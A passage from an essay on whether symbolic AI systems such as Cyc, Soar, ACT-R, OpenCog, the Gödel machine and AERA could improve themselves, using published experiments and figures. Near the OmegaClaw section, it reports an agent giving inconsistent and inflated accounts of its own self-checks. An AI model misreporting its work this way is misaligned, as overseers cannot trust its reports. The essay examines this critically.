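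Cyc also had trouble using what it knew. Lenat and Marcus give the example of working out whether a person watching their daughter take her first step is smiling. This requires six common-sense rules, including that people love their children and that a first step is an accomplishment, and about half a dozen deductions to connect them. Cyc had to find those six rules among tens of millions. CycL could also express beliefs about other people's beliefs, and no known general method reasons quickly in a language that expressive. Cyc's general theorem prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row before the team switched it off in the early 2010s.

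The team relied instead on special-purpose reasoners, each fast on one kind of problem. One balanced chemical equations. Another stored chains of locations in advance, so Cyc could look up in one step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. There were 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. When Cyc was too slow in a new application, the staff asked human experts what shortcuts they used and often wrote a new reasoner based on the answer. Adding knowledge gave Cyc more to search through but no way to search faster, and the staff were still the ones making those improvements.

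A third problem was that Cyc could seldom detect its own errors. EURISKO could test a fleet in a simulated battle, but Cyc had to rely mostly on its stored assertions and the judgement of its staff. Checking for contradictions catches a false statement only if it conflicts with something already in the system. Early on, Cyc concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue, because it had a rule that bronze stays bronze when it melts but no rule that a statue has to keep its shape. A person could notice this and add the missing rule. If Cyc had been reading on its own, it might have stored many such errors and drawn further conclusions from them. The experiments in Lenat's plan could have exposed some of these errors, but they were due to start only after Cyc had done its reading.

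It is hard to tell which of these obstacles mattered most, because Cycorp kept the full system private. It released part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc in 2001 and withdrew it in 2017, and a larger version for researchers closed in 2019. According to Liu, Cyc never took part in public benchmarks. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, says Cyc's biggest problem from an academic perspective was that it was proprietary. Secrecy probably reduced the outside help the project received, but it is a better explanation for how little we know about the stall than for why Cyc stalled.

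### The case for Cyc

Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, considers Cyc neither a success nor a failure. He describes it as a groundbreaking experiment that "never fully gelled", and points out that very few AI companies have lasted as long. He also quotes the AI researcher Ken Forbus, whose group has used Cyc's representations for decades. Forbus says Cyc was the first project to show that symbolic reasoning can scale up to significant portions of common sense. He says industry now has knowledge bases with billions of facts, but none can express as wide a range of human thoughts as Cyc.

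Customers did find uses for Cyc. At the Cleveland Clinic, doctors typed requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system found candidates for clinical studies and explained its choices. MIT Technology Review also reported that Cyc spotted a possible case of insider trading. Cyc inferred from an organisational chart that two people knew each other because they had sat next to each other years earlier.

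Lenat later said that the Cleveland project had needed 120,000 new assertions, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the project's queries were already in the knowledge base. If that is right, much of Cyc's general knowledge carried over to a new field, which supports Lenat's view that common sense is worth storing. But people still had to add the 120,000 new assertions.

Cycorp survived Lenat's death in 2023 and, as of 2026, sells software to hospitals. Its home page, *The Next Generation of Enterprise AI*, lists products for setting billing levels, managing denied claims, forecasting the care patients will need after discharge, and staffing. The company says that more than 200 hospitals trust its software. It still promotes Cyc's codified common sense as an alternative to statistical methods, but it markets Cyc for automating hospital work and does not promise that the system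 will teach itself.

### What language models imply for the threshold

In his last paper, Lenat looked to language models for the missing step. He and Marcus describe asking GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to translate a question into CycL. The question was whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The translation amazed the Cyc team at first glance, but it wrongly put the date as the thing that touched the object and left out "you". Lenat and Marcus thought the translation might still be close enough for Cyc to repair.

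Lenat and Marcus proposed turning this into a loop. A language model would translate large amounts of text into rough CycL, and Cyc would correct each statement and check whether it could already prove or disprove it. Cyc would also turn its existing assertions into English for the model to translate back. Cyc already had the correct CycL for these, so each attempt could be marked automatically and used to improve the model. Better translations would add to Cyc's knowledge, which would provide more examples for training the model. This is the same idea as the knowledge pump, but with a language model used to read the text. The GPT-3 translation is the only trial of the proposal that Lenat and Marcus describe.

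Lenat's theory made it hard to explain how a language model could help at all. He had argued that a program can't learn to understand language from text until people have given it a large store of common sense. Language models learned from text without one, and by his own account they had become better at language than Cyc. Lenat and Marcus replied that the chatbots of 2023 were mostly "remembering and espousing" rather than understanding, and gave examples of mistakes no person would make. But the models either handled language that well without common sense or acquired common sense from text. In both cases, decades of entering knowledge by hand were not a necessary first step.

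Hand-checked knowledge may still be useful even if no model needs it to start learning. Chaudhri et al. (2025) argue in *A community‐driven vision for a new knowledge resource for AI* that AI still lacks a general, verifiable source of knowledge like the one Cyc was meant to be, and that language models struggle because of gaps in what they know. Such a resource could help check a model's answers.

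Lenat's claim about rising returns was also partly right. A trained language model can pick up a new task from a few examples, while an untrained one can't, so broad knowledge does seem to make further learning easier. He was wrong about where that knowledge had to come from. Language models have a different design and got past the obstacle that stopped Cyc, which favours the view that Cyc stalled because of its design. But Cyc never read unaided, so nobody knows whether its learning would have sped up past the threshold or levelled off.

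## How learning in Soar and ACT-R behaved over long runs

Researchers tracked long-run learning much more closely in Soar, and to a lesser extent in ACT-R, than in Cyc. They gave a program hundreds or thousands of problems in a row and recorded what it learned and how long it took. These runs are the closest the older work comes to a controlled test of whether learning makes further learning easier.

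### From an impasse to a new rule

Soar treats every task as a search. A state describes the current situation, and an operator is an action that turns one state into another. In each cycle, Soar applies every rule whose conditions fit the current state. Some rules propose operators and others rank them. If the rules single out one operator, Soar applies it and begins the next cycle. If they don't, Soar reaches an impasse and creates a substate, a separate workspace for working out which operator to choose.

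Suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to have C on B. The legal moves are C onto B, C onto the table, and B onto C. A new program has no rule for choosing between them, so it reaches an impasse, which creates a substate. There it tries out the moves, finds that putting C on B achieves the goal, and returns a preference for that move.

Chunking then traces this result back to the facts it depended on and replaces the names of the blocks with variables. *Long-Term Symbolic Learning* (Kennedy and Trafton, 2007) includes a rule that Soar learned this way. It applies when one block is on a second, the second and a third are on the table, and the goal is to have the first on the third. If moving the first block onto the third is an available move, the rule ranks it above any other. The next time Soar meets this situation, with any blocks, it makes the move without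 an impasse.

The rule saves work, but Soar could already have worked out everything in it. Zito-Wolf (1991), in a *Book Review* of a study of similar methods, points out that these methods all restate existing knowledge and can't absorb anything it doesn't imply. Soar is a partial exception because it can consult an outside source during a substate and store the answer as a rule.

Chunking also leaves the architecture unchanged. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) explains that chunking adds rules but never modifies, replaces or deletes them. Soar can't inspect or rewrite its own rules, whereas EURISKO could rewrite its heuristics and often damaged them. Soar's long runs therefore test whether accumulated knowledge compounds, but they are hardly a test of self-redesign.

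### When rules cost more than they save

Steven Minton identified the utility problem in 1988 while working on PRODIGY, a problem solver that learned rules to guide its search. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) wrote in *Acquiring effective search control rules* that such a rule has to save more time in total than the system spends testing whether it applies.

PRODIGY monitored each rule and discarded those that took more time than they saved. Zito-Wolf reports that it typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With these it solved problems two to three times faster in three simple domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. Kennedy and Trafton describe a more extreme result from other researchers, who randomly deleted rules from a program that had learned from 5,000 training problems. The program's performance improved until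 about 90% of the learned rules were gone.

In Soar, even a few rules could cause problems. Tambe and colleagues ran eight small tasks before and after learning, and measured the number of steps separately from the time per step.

| Task | Reduction in number of steps | Increase in time per step | Overall speedup | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 11.6-fold | 1.1-fold | 10.3 | 10 |
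| Waterjug | 9.1-fold | 1.8-fold | 5.2 | 11 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.2-fold | 1.2-fold | 5.2 | 4 |
| Farmer | 11.1-fold | 2.2-fold | 5.0 | 14 |
| Eight-puzzle | 6.5-fold | 6.7-fold | 0.99 | 11 |
| Grid | 13.5-fold | 17-fold | 0.85 | 14 |
| 2-Queens | 5.2-fold | 17-fold | 0.32 | 3 |
| Magic square | 6.6-fold | 25-fold | 0.25 | 5 |

Learning reduced the number of steps at least fivefold in every task. But in the last four tasks, each step took so much longer that Soar gained no speed or ended up slower. On the magic square, five new rules made Soar four times slower. These were the only such cases among several dozen tasks in the project's history, but a system meant to run without supervision couldn't rely on avoiding such rules.

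The grid task shows where the extra computation came from. Soar had to find a path between two points on a grid, and it learned a general rule for destinations four steps away. The rule only required each point on the path to be connected to the next, so Soar had to follow every possible four-step path to check it. With four neighbours at each point, that made 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches, compared with 4 per step before learning.

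Tambe and colleagues dealt with this by restricting what rules could express. Each point now had one neighbour above, one below, one to the left and one to the right, instead of a set of "connected" points. A learned rule then described a single route, such as up, right, up, right, and took four partial matches to check. But it applied to far fewer problems, and Soar needed 25 such rules to reach every destination the one general rule had covered.

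In a trial with six-step paths on a five-by-five grid, the restricted version learned 142 rules, compared with 17 for the original, but it ran faster after learning. It finished in 3.1 seconds, while the original took 12.7. In the worst case, however, the number of rules needed grows exponentially with path length. The restriction then still protects Soar from a sudden slowdown, but Soar may never learn enough rules to benefit much.

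Kim and Rosenbloom (1996) found a way to keep the general rules. They made the check for each rule follow the structure of the reasoning that had produced it, so Soar no longer searched through combinations that were not part of that reasoning. Grid problems took 0.46 seconds on average without learning, 1.42 seconds with ordinary learned rules and 0.34 seconds with the new kind. On the magic square, Soar with ordinary learned rules ran out of memory during the first of nine subproblems. With the new rules, it averaged half a second per subproblem, nine times faster than without learning.

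### Ten thousand rules, then a hundred thousand

Thousands of rules might together require a lot of computation, even if each one requires little. Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell (1992), in *Learning 10,000 Chunks*, investigated this with Dispatcher-Soar, a program that sent messages to the right people in a simulated organisation of 61 people. A typical task was to reach everyone who worked on marketing for a certain project. The program had to look up the staff and their lines of communication in an external database. It started with 1,819 rules and learned another 10,112 while solving 200 randomly generated problems.

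The experimenters also set aside ten test problems and gave them to versions of the program that had learned from none, some or all of the 200, so that differences in difficulty wouldn't distort the comparison. The version that had learned from all 200 needed a seventh as many cycles to solve the test problems as the version that had learned from none.

The experimenters were surprised that the work of matching rules in each cycle didn't increase. But the total time per cycle rose from 1.28 seconds at the start to about 1.75 after 10,000 new rules, for reasons they couldn't identify. If the test problems slowed down by the same amount, the program was still about five times faster overall.

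This is good evidence that learning helped, but the gains didn't compound. The number of cycles followed a power law, so each doubling of experience cut it by the same percentage, which is about 22% for a sevenfold speedup over 200 problems. Learning from the first problem would therefore remove about 22% of the original cycles, while learning from the second hundred problems would remove only about 4%. Part of this decline is unavoidable, because a program that has already eliminated most of the cycles has few left to eliminate. But speed, measured as problems solved per cycle, also grew more slowly as experience accumulated.

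Soar also did not learn rules any faster as the run went on. It added one about every 6.3 cycles throughout, so later problems, which took fewer cycles, produced fewer rules. The first problem produced 556 rules, while the average over all 200 problems was 51. Only about 10% of the rules were ever used in a later problem, although rules learned near the end of the run had few chances to be used.

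The slowdown appeared in longer runs. *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (Doorenbos, 1993) describes a system that learned 113,938 rules and reports that the standard matching methods didn't scale well. *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems* (Doorenbos, 1995) examined several Soar programs that each learned at least 100,000 rules. In every program, matching time rose in proportion to the number of rules, even with the best existing methods.

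Soar's standard matching method, Rete, stores partial matches in a network so that it doesn't have to start again after every change. Each junction in the network combines two lists of partial matches. If one list is empty, the combination produces nothing, but Rete still does some work there whenever the other list changes. With 100,000 rules, most of Rete's work was wasted in this way. Doorenbos's version, Rete/UL, disconnects such junctions until they are needed again. It ran about a hundred times faster than Rete on programs of this size, and it reduced or removed the utility problem in every program tested. One program still slowed down as it learned, but much less than it did with Rete.

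Kim and Rosenbloom credit this line of work with making it possible to learn and use over a million rules, but the two papers they cite report 10,112 and 113,938. The better-supported figure is therefore a little over 100,000 in a single system. Even that number contradicts the earlier belief that the time spent matching rules would soon cancel out the gains from learning. But the hundredfold improvement came from Doorenbos changing a part of Soar that Soar couldn't change.

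### Where learning stopped

A faster matcher lets Soar keep more rules, but only if Soar has more to learn. Newell had expected learning to continue at a roughly constant rate. Kennedy and De Jong tested this in *Characteristics of Long-term Learning in Soar* (2003) by running Soar on long series of problems in several domains.

Kennedy and De Jong had Soar rearrange a few blocks into a new configuration, and gave it five series of 500 random problems for each number of blocks. With three blocks there are 169 possible problems, and Soar learned its last rule between the 11th and the 139th problem, depending on the series. With four blocks there are 5,329 possible problems, but Soar learned its last rule between the 13th and the 76th, when it had seen less than 2% of the possible problems.

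Soar stopped learning so early because its rules were general, which is a success. Soar learns only when it reaches an impasse, so it stops learning once its rules always determine a next move, even if that move isn't the best one.

Learning lasted longer in richer domains. A program that controlled a tank in a simulated battle was still learning after 100,000 actions, though more and more slowly. Kennedy and De Jong also reanalysed a Dispatcher-Soar run of 6,550 different problems. The program divided its work into 20 parts. Its overall rate of learning was roughly constant, but nine of the parts stopped learning altogether, four of them within the first 100 problems, and two more were heading that way. Seven settled at a steady rate, and the other two never learned any rules. The overall rate can therefore stay steady even when much of a program has nothing left to learn.

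At best, then, the rate of learning stayed constant, and that required a constant supply of new problems. If learning had compounded, the system should have learned faster over time or gained more from each new rule, but the experiments showed no sign of either. They didn't include a swap test, in which a fresh Soar and an experienced one learn the same unfamiliar subject to see whether the experienced one learns it faster.

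About half of the learned rules were never used. The tank program, for example, saved 4,437 rules. It used 2,591 of them at least once and 1,130 of them more than ten times. Kennedy and De Jong tried deleting any learned rule that had gone unused for 5,000 cycles. Over ten runs of 10,000 actions each, this significantly reduced the total time. Deletion was safe because the program kept its original knowledge and could work out a forgotten rule again. It would have been much riskier if Soar had been learning things it couldn't otherwise have known.

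### Two ways to run out

Kennedy and Trafton later compared Soar with ACT-R on an even simpler version of the blocks task, with three blocks and 30 possible problems, each solvable in one move. Both systems stopped learning rules, but at very different points.

| | Soar | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Last new rule (average of five runs) | Problem 15 | Problem 1,751 |
| Rules learned | 8 | 34–37 |
| Rules used | 4 | 26–27 |
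| Type of rule | Applies to any blocks in the right arrangement | Applies to particular named blocks |

If the names of the blocks don't matter, the 30 problems reduce to five kinds with six problems each. In one kind, all three blocks start in a tower and the only legal move is to take the top block off, so Soar doesn't need a rule to choose a move. The other four kinds do need a rule, which is probably why Soar used exactly four.

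ACT-R learned more cautiously. It tried moves at random, stored the successful ones as facts, and recalled them when a problem came up again. Each time it recalled a fact, it also created a rule that made the move directly, but it began using a rule only after creating it several times. Since each rule named particular blocks, ACT-R needed about one rule for each of the 30 problems.

Both systems stopped learning because they had learned the whole task. Kennedy and Trafton make no claim about domains with an unlimited number of problems, and their result doesn't imply that learning must stop there. It does show that a learner can stall without any fault in its design, once it has nothing left to learn from the task.

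ACT-R also had trouble on long runs, using more and more memory until it froze. This happened after as few as 340 problems on a small Macintosh and more than 32,000 on a larger PC. It also happened when ACT-R counted to ten over and over, a task in which it learned no new rules. So unlike Soar's problem, this one wasn't caused by the computation needed to match rules.

Kennedy and Trafton found two causes. ACT-R kept the internal names of temporary copies it no longer needed, which a small change to the code fixed. The other cause was in the theory. ACT-R gives each stored fact an activation, B, which determines how easily it can recall the fact:

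B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d) + β

Each t is the time since one past use of the fact, d controls how quickly the effect of a use fades, and β is a constant. Suppose d is 0.5, β is zero, and ACT-R used a fact 1, 4 and 16 seconds ago. The sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so B is about 0.56. Every use adds a term, and ACT-R has to store the time of each use for as long as it runs. After a million uses, it would have to add a million terms to determine whether it could recall one fact.

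With a newer formula, ACT-R stores exact times only for the most recent uses and estimates the contribution of earlier ones from how many there were. With this formula and the fix for temporary names, ACT-R solved 1,000 block problems without failing. The formula makes ACT-R a slightly less faithful model of human memory, and nobody knew how much history such a model needs.

Slowing down was therefore mostly an engineering problem. Researchers partly remedied it in Soar and ACT-R with methods such as restricted rules, better matching, forgetting and more efficient records. But these wouldn't give Soar anything more to learn about three blocks. That would require new problems or new information, which chunking doesn't produce.

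### What the designers wanted

Neither Soar nor ACT-R was intended to redesign itself. Tambe and colleagues describe the Soar project's goal as a system capable of "general intelligent behavior and autonomous existence". In 1990, Newell also proposed Soar as a unified theory of human cognition. ACT-R was more narrowly a model of the human mind, which is why its designers cared so much about how it forgets.

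The power law is disappointing for anyone who hopes that learning will compound, but Newell and his colleagues counted it in Soar's favour because human skill improves with practice along the same kind of curve. They also had reasons for not letting Soar manage its own rules. Tambe and colleagues considered a fixed mechanism to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each rule, but rejected it because no fixed mechanism can cover every situation and Soar would be unable to overrule its mistakes. Soar couldn't do the weighing by ordinary reasoning either, because its design prevents it from examining its rules.

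Most users ran Soar with learning turned off, which is the default setting. Kennedy and De Jong heard from other researchers that many left it off because chunking made the program's behaviour hard to understand. TacAir-Soar, a simulated pilot with thousands of rules, ran for hours without learning anything. The evidence on how Soar learns over long runs therefore comes from a few experimenters, and it is debatable whether Soar counts as a failure of self-improvement.

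### Learning from an outside source

Dispatcher-Soar could already get around the limits of its own knowledge by looking things up in a database and storing the answers as rules. These lookups produced 38% of its learned rules. Doorenbos and colleagues report that it solved 42 of the 200 problems without consulting the database. It still needed the database on the last problem, so it had not yet stored everything it needed from a record of only 61 people.

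A language model could be a much larger source of the same kind. Laird and colleagues have since connected Soar to language models for this purpose, and the Soar agent checks the model's suggestions before acting on them. Learning should last longer with such a source, because the agent can obtain answers that its own rules don't imply. But the earlier runs give no reason to expect learning to speed up, since Soar learned rules only at a steady rate when it had a steady supply of new problems. The language model also stays the same however much Soar learns from it, unless someone uses the results to train a better one.

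Errors would also matter more. Dispatcher-Soar could rely on its database, but a language model is sometimes wrong. If Soar turned a wrong answer into a rule, the rule would prevent the impasse that might have led Soar to reconsider the answer.

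## OpenCog and other designs meant to rewrite themselves

Soar's designers did not let it change its own learning mechanism, but Ben Goertzel, the main designer of OpenCog, eventually wanted a system that would study its own code and write a better version. Goertzel's team released much of an earlier system, Novamente, as OpenCog in 2008. They hoped to use it to build CogPrime, a design described in a two-volume book of more than 1,000 pages.

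### Several methods around one graph

In *CogPrime Overview*, Goertzel (2012) argued that no single algorithm would produce human-level intelligence, and that researchers had not yet combined the existing ones in the right way. CogPrime was his attempt to combine them. Its central component is the Atomspace, a large network of nodes and links. Links can join more than two nodes and point to other links, so the network can hold statements about statements. It can also hold small programs.

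Several methods work on this shared store. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draws conclusions from uncertain statements. MOSES learns programs by a kind of evolution. It produces many variants of a small program, scores them and bases the next batch on the best. ECAN allocates attention through an artificial currency. Items in the store that help to reach a goal receive more of it, and the items with the most get the most processing time.

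Each method, when used alone, can search only a tiny fraction of the possible inferences or programs because their number grows so quickly. Goertzel expected the methods to help each other overcome such obstacles, and he called this interaction cognitive synergy.

His main example was a robot whose teacher asks it to build something new out of blocks. One process blends the concepts "car" and "man" into "car man". MOSES searches for a procedure to build an arm, and PLN or an internal simulation estimates how well each candidate would work, so the robot doesn't have to build them all. PLN also predicts that a tall, thin structure may fall over. Meanwhile, ECAN directs processing towards whatever seems relevant to cars, men and blocks.

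This was a thought experiment about a finished system. Goertzel pointed out that even such a simple task needs nearly every part of CogPrime, so until nearly all of it works together, "it's hard to do any meaningful test of the system". He thought getting to that point would take at least dozens of person-years of expert work, and that a system that could pass the blocks test would be "not that far" from adult human intelligence.

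A team that works this way gets little warning if its central idea is wrong. MOSES might work well in isolation, but that wouldn't show that MOSES and PLN make each other stronger. Five years later, *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) defined cognitive synergy mathematically and presented this as a hopeful step towards evaluating how much synergy a design allows, but the project still had no established measure for its most important hypothesis.

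### When the system was supposed to start changing itself

In 2011, OpenCog could modify a mental process through learning only if its developers had written the process in Combo, a Lisp-like language, rather than in C++ or Python. Combo programs ran much more slowly and were hard to debug. *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features* (Goertzel, 2011) mentioned a plan to remove this restriction. OpenCog would load its own C++ code into its knowledge base, reason about it, write out a modified version and recompile itself.

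Goertzel also doubted that rewriting code was the right thing to look for. If OpenCog improved its method of inference, it would hardly matter whether that method was in C++ or Combo. He proposed a measure that ignores where a change occurs:

degree of self-programming = amount learned about a feature × how critical the feature is to the system's intelligence

A feature is critical if changes in it help to predict changes in the system's intelligence. Learning one dog's name would score close to zero, while learning a better way to choose which inferences to try would score highly. This distinction is more useful than the one between code and data, but applying it requires measuring the system's intelligence before and after a change. Goertzel had a formal definition of intelligence, but he said it was not a practical test.

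By 2012 he expected radical self-improvement only from a system that was already "sufficiently advanced". One method was supercompilation, which replaces a procedure with a much faster one that gives the same results. On its own, this resembles the compiler that speeds itself up and then levels off, since the speedup adds no new ideas. The other was theorem proving. A human-level CogPrime system would learn computer science and mathematics, then prove which new algorithms would best help it reach its goals.

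Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) later gave the most explicit schedule in *OpenCog Hyperon*. They wrote that the system's knowledge and rules of thumb would evolve at first, but that its core algorithms would stay fixed until it passed the human level. They also sketched a design for the stage after that, named GOLEM, in which one program acts in the world while another searches for better versions of it, tests them before installing them and restores the old version if something goes wrong. The plan therefore included an improver and an evaluator, but people would have to build a human-level AI before either was applied to the core algorithms.

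### What OpenCog delivered

A roadmap on the project's website gave 2019–2021 as the date for "Full-On Human Level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The working applications were far more modest. In 2007 and 2008, a variant of the system controlled virtual dogs that learned new behaviour from imitation and reward and responded to simple commands. Experiments with a small humanoid robot followed. Other users combined OpenCog's language and reasoning tools to generate biological hypotheses from research abstracts, or used MOSES to analyse genetic and financial data.

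Around 2020, when the roadmap called for human-level intelligence, several developers were considering rebuilding OpenCog almost from scratch. Goertzel and colleagues attribute this mainly to the software scaling poorly and being hard to use. Two developers had connected OpenCog to Torch, a neural network library, but OpenCog was so much slower than the networks that the combination was inefficient.

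The project also had too few people. Goertzel said it had "pretty much failed" to attract a large community of volunteers, because OpenCog was difficult to use, had no simple demonstrations and pursued a goal that was unpopular at the time. *The Open Cognition Project*, a page on OpenCog's wiki, says efforts to simplify the system had "mixed" results and directs volunteers to a long list of immature and incomplete projects. On funding, Goertzel joked that Hyperon would be much better off if he had thought of inventing Bitcoin in the 1990s.

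Critics had a more basic objection, that a program able to rewrite itself still needs a way to find rewrites that help, and without one it will mostly damage itself. Lisp programs had been able to modify their own code for decades, and EURISKO had gained little from doing so. The critics thought none of OpenCog's components was strong enough to do better, and that linking them through a shared network wouldn't change that.

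Goertzel answered his critics with cognitive synergy, the idea that components that are weak separately become strong together. An experiment could therefore have settled the disagreement. Slow software and a shortage of volunteers explain why the developers never finished the system, but they aren't evidence for or against the critics' prediction about what a finished system would do.

### Hyperon and its language-model agent

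The rebuilt system, OpenCog Hyperon, has its own programming language, MeTTa. Goertzel had long thought that serious AI researchers should resist the temptation to create new languages, since they can easily spend thirty years on the language and never get to the AI. He made an exception because MeTTa programs are part of the Atomspace. They can search it for a pattern and replace what they find, including parts of other MeTTa programs. This removes much of the old division between C++ and Combo.

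MeTTa programs can call functions written in other languages but can't inspect them. In 2023 these functions included "match", the pattern-matching operation on which the whole language depends. A MeTTa program could therefore rewrite its rules of inference, but it couldn't change the code that found and applied them, just as Soar couldn't change its matcher.

Goertzel and colleagues acknowledged that their early versions lacked many abilities of an ordinary one-year-old. They had tested a version of the Atomspace on five servers with 300 million items, but only with simple algorithms, and hoped to release a first public version by the end of March 2024. They still thought human-level AI might be three to ten years away. They didn't expect language models to reach it alone, and planned to use them as specialised modules controlled by explicit knowledge and reasoning.

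The agent Goertzel's team was running in 2026 has nearly the reverse balance. Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* describes OmegaClaw, in which ordinary language models handle the dialogue and a thin layer of Hyperon provides memory and some symbolic reasoning. Its first version took a couple of hundred lines of MeTTa. The team named the first OmegaClaw agent Max Botnick.

According to the post's subtitle, the agent "reprogrammed itself". Goertzel first used several language models to write a mathematical paper about when honesty benefits an intelligent agent. Max identified a weakness in the paper's assumption that an agent can detect its own false beliefs: an agent that keeps its beliefs in separate compartments may never compare the ones that conflict. Max proposed regular checks across compartments, whether or not the agent had noticed a problem. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem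 about such checks.

A few days later, Goertzel asked Max whether it could put the idea into practice. Max listed several modules it had already written, but added that "these aren't running in my continuous loop". It described the system for scheduling the checks as "validated but dormant". Goertzel writes elsewhere in the post that Max did go on to change its own code, but Max reported these modules as written and not yet switched on.

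The agent's reports are also a poor substitute for measurement. Max cited an earlier check of seven of its beliefs about itself as evidence for its objection. In one message, it said that five of the seven were inflated and that only a colleague's challenge exposed them. In a later message, it said the colleague had caught two.

Goertzel reports no measurement of the agent before and after any change to itself. He says that talking to it gives a stronger impression of somebody being there than talking to an ordinary chatbot does. The team could easily set up a basic experiment by switching on the new checks in one copy of Max, leaving them off in another, and having someone who doesn't know which is which count the inflated beliefs in each. They would also need a copy without the Hyperon layer, because the language model may account for most of what Max achieves. A good result would show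 only that the agent had become more accurate. The team would need a swap test to find out whether it had become better at making improvements.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter design in 2003. His Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will help.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms describing its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function, which specifies what the machine should maximise, such as total future reward. The proof searcher looks for a proof that switching to a particular new program now has higher expected utility than continuing with the old one. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the switch. The new program may include a new proof searcher.

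A rewrite is worthwhile only if it gains the machine more reward than it loses while rewriting. Suppose a machine earns one unit of reward an hour and has 1,000 hours left. A rewrite would take 10 hours, during which the machine would earn nothing, and would then raise its hourly reward by 5%. The machine would earn 990 × 1.05 = 1,039.5 units instead of 1,000, so the rewrite is worthwhile. With 100 hours left, it would earn 90 × 1.05 = 94.5 units instead of 100, so it should not rewrite its code.

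This example leaves out the fact that a machine keeping its old code also keeps searching, and might soon find a better rewrite. The proof therefore has to show that switching now is better than waiting. This requirement is why Schmidhuber could prove that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and utility function.

The guarantee applies only to rewrites that the machine makes, so a Gödel machine that never finds a proof satisfies the theorem but never improves. Its evaluator accepts no bad change as long as its axioms are true, but its improver may produce no changes at all. EURISKO produced plenty of changes, but its own rules could corrupt the evaluator that judged them.

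Nil Geisweiller, the lead developer of PLN, writes in the 2023 paper by Goertzel and colleagues that proving a rewrite useful probably takes a long chain of reasoning, and that such chains are extremely hard to find. A system could study its past attempts to learn which steps tend to work, but it has to succeed at least once before it can tell success from failure. Geisweiller suggests starting with very simple rewrites, such as adjusting one parameter, and working up to harder proofs. He also hopes that reasoning skills learned on outside problems will carry over to proofs about the system itself, though he says the extent of this "remains to be seen".

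Some critics of self-modifying AI have made the stronger claim that the necessary proofs are impossible, but the theorem they cite doesn't show this. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a given way. A machine doesn't need such a method. It can pick a promising rewrite, look for a proof, and move on if it finds none within an hour. It will miss some good rewrites this way but still find others.

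The axioms are a more serious obstacle. Facts about programs are enough to prove that a new procedure gives the same answers in fewer steps, but proving that a new way of learning will earn more reward also requires a description of the environment accurate enough to predict the reward. A better theorem prover would shorten the search for a proof, but it couldn't supply that description.

Ren and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, regard the Gödel machine as the theoretical ceiling for self-improvement. They say older self-modifying systems made limited progress because they had to search through low-level code or neural network weights. Language models can propose meaningful changes, which leaves far fewer possibilities to search. The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine uses a language model this way and tests its changes instead of proving that they are improvements.

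### Ikon Flux and AERA

*Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Thórisson and Helgason, 2012) compared Soar, ACT-R and several other architectures, and found that few working systems could change how they learned. Even proposals for how to achieve this were scarce. Researchers had demonstrated each architecture on different tasks and had no mature common test, so it was hard to tell whether one was more capable than another.

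One system in their comparison, Ikon Flux, was aimed directly at what they call self-growth. Its designer, Eric Nivel, later worked with Thórisson and others on a successor, AERA. In 2013 they described AERA as an example of "bounded recursive self-improvement", meaning that it improves its own operation while it runs, within limits its designers set. It starts with a small amount of hand-written knowledge and builds small models of what causes what in its surroundings and in its own behaviour. It uses these models to predict events, choose actions and decide which reasoning to do first.

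In its main demonstration, AERA watched people hold a simple interview and learned to take part in one. This is hard to learn by observation because it involves speech, gestures and timing. AERA improved its stock of models, but the routines that built them remained part of the program its designers had written. Knowing more may help AERA learn faster, as Lenat hoped it would for Cyc, but the demonstration didn't test whether AERA had become better at learning something else.

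### Tests that failed and tests that never began

Of these projects, EURISKO came closest to a real test of recursive self-improvement, though without experimental controls. Its attempts to rewrite its control procedure failed, which is a negative result. AERA was a small test of whether a system can extend its own knowledge in one domain. Soar's long runs tested something similar with much better measurements.

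Neither OpenCog nor the Gödel machine reached the stage at which its test could begin. If OpenCog had redesigned its inference engine twenty times and gained less each time, that would be good evidence of a low k. But its developers wrote every version themselves, so there is no series of gains from which to estimate k.

The failure to reach that stage counts against the hope that a small team could assemble known methods into a human-level system within a decade or so, and against the dates that OpenCog's developers set. Under their plan, the system could redesign its core algorithms only after it passed the human level. This kind of self-improvement therefore couldn't help anyone reach that level, and people would have to do all the work up to that point.

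## How far the failures can be generalised

People have explained the record of these projects in at least four ways, which lead to different expectations about language models.

### Four explanations

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog about whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts and a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011.

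Yudkowsky thought EURISKO stalled because its improver was too weak. He called the program "more recursive than either humans or natural selection", since it could alter even the rules it used to alter its rules. But it chose its changes blindly or by simple procedures, so each change led, on average, to fewer than one other (k stayed below 1). It lacked what Yudkowsky called insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the possibilities. Someone who knows calculus, for example, can solve many physics problems without searching for each answer separately. If Yudkowsky was right, a similar loop with a stronger improver might not stall. When *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) suggested rebuilding the program, Yudkowsky warned that this was "a path that leads to shattered planets" if anyone followed it far enough.

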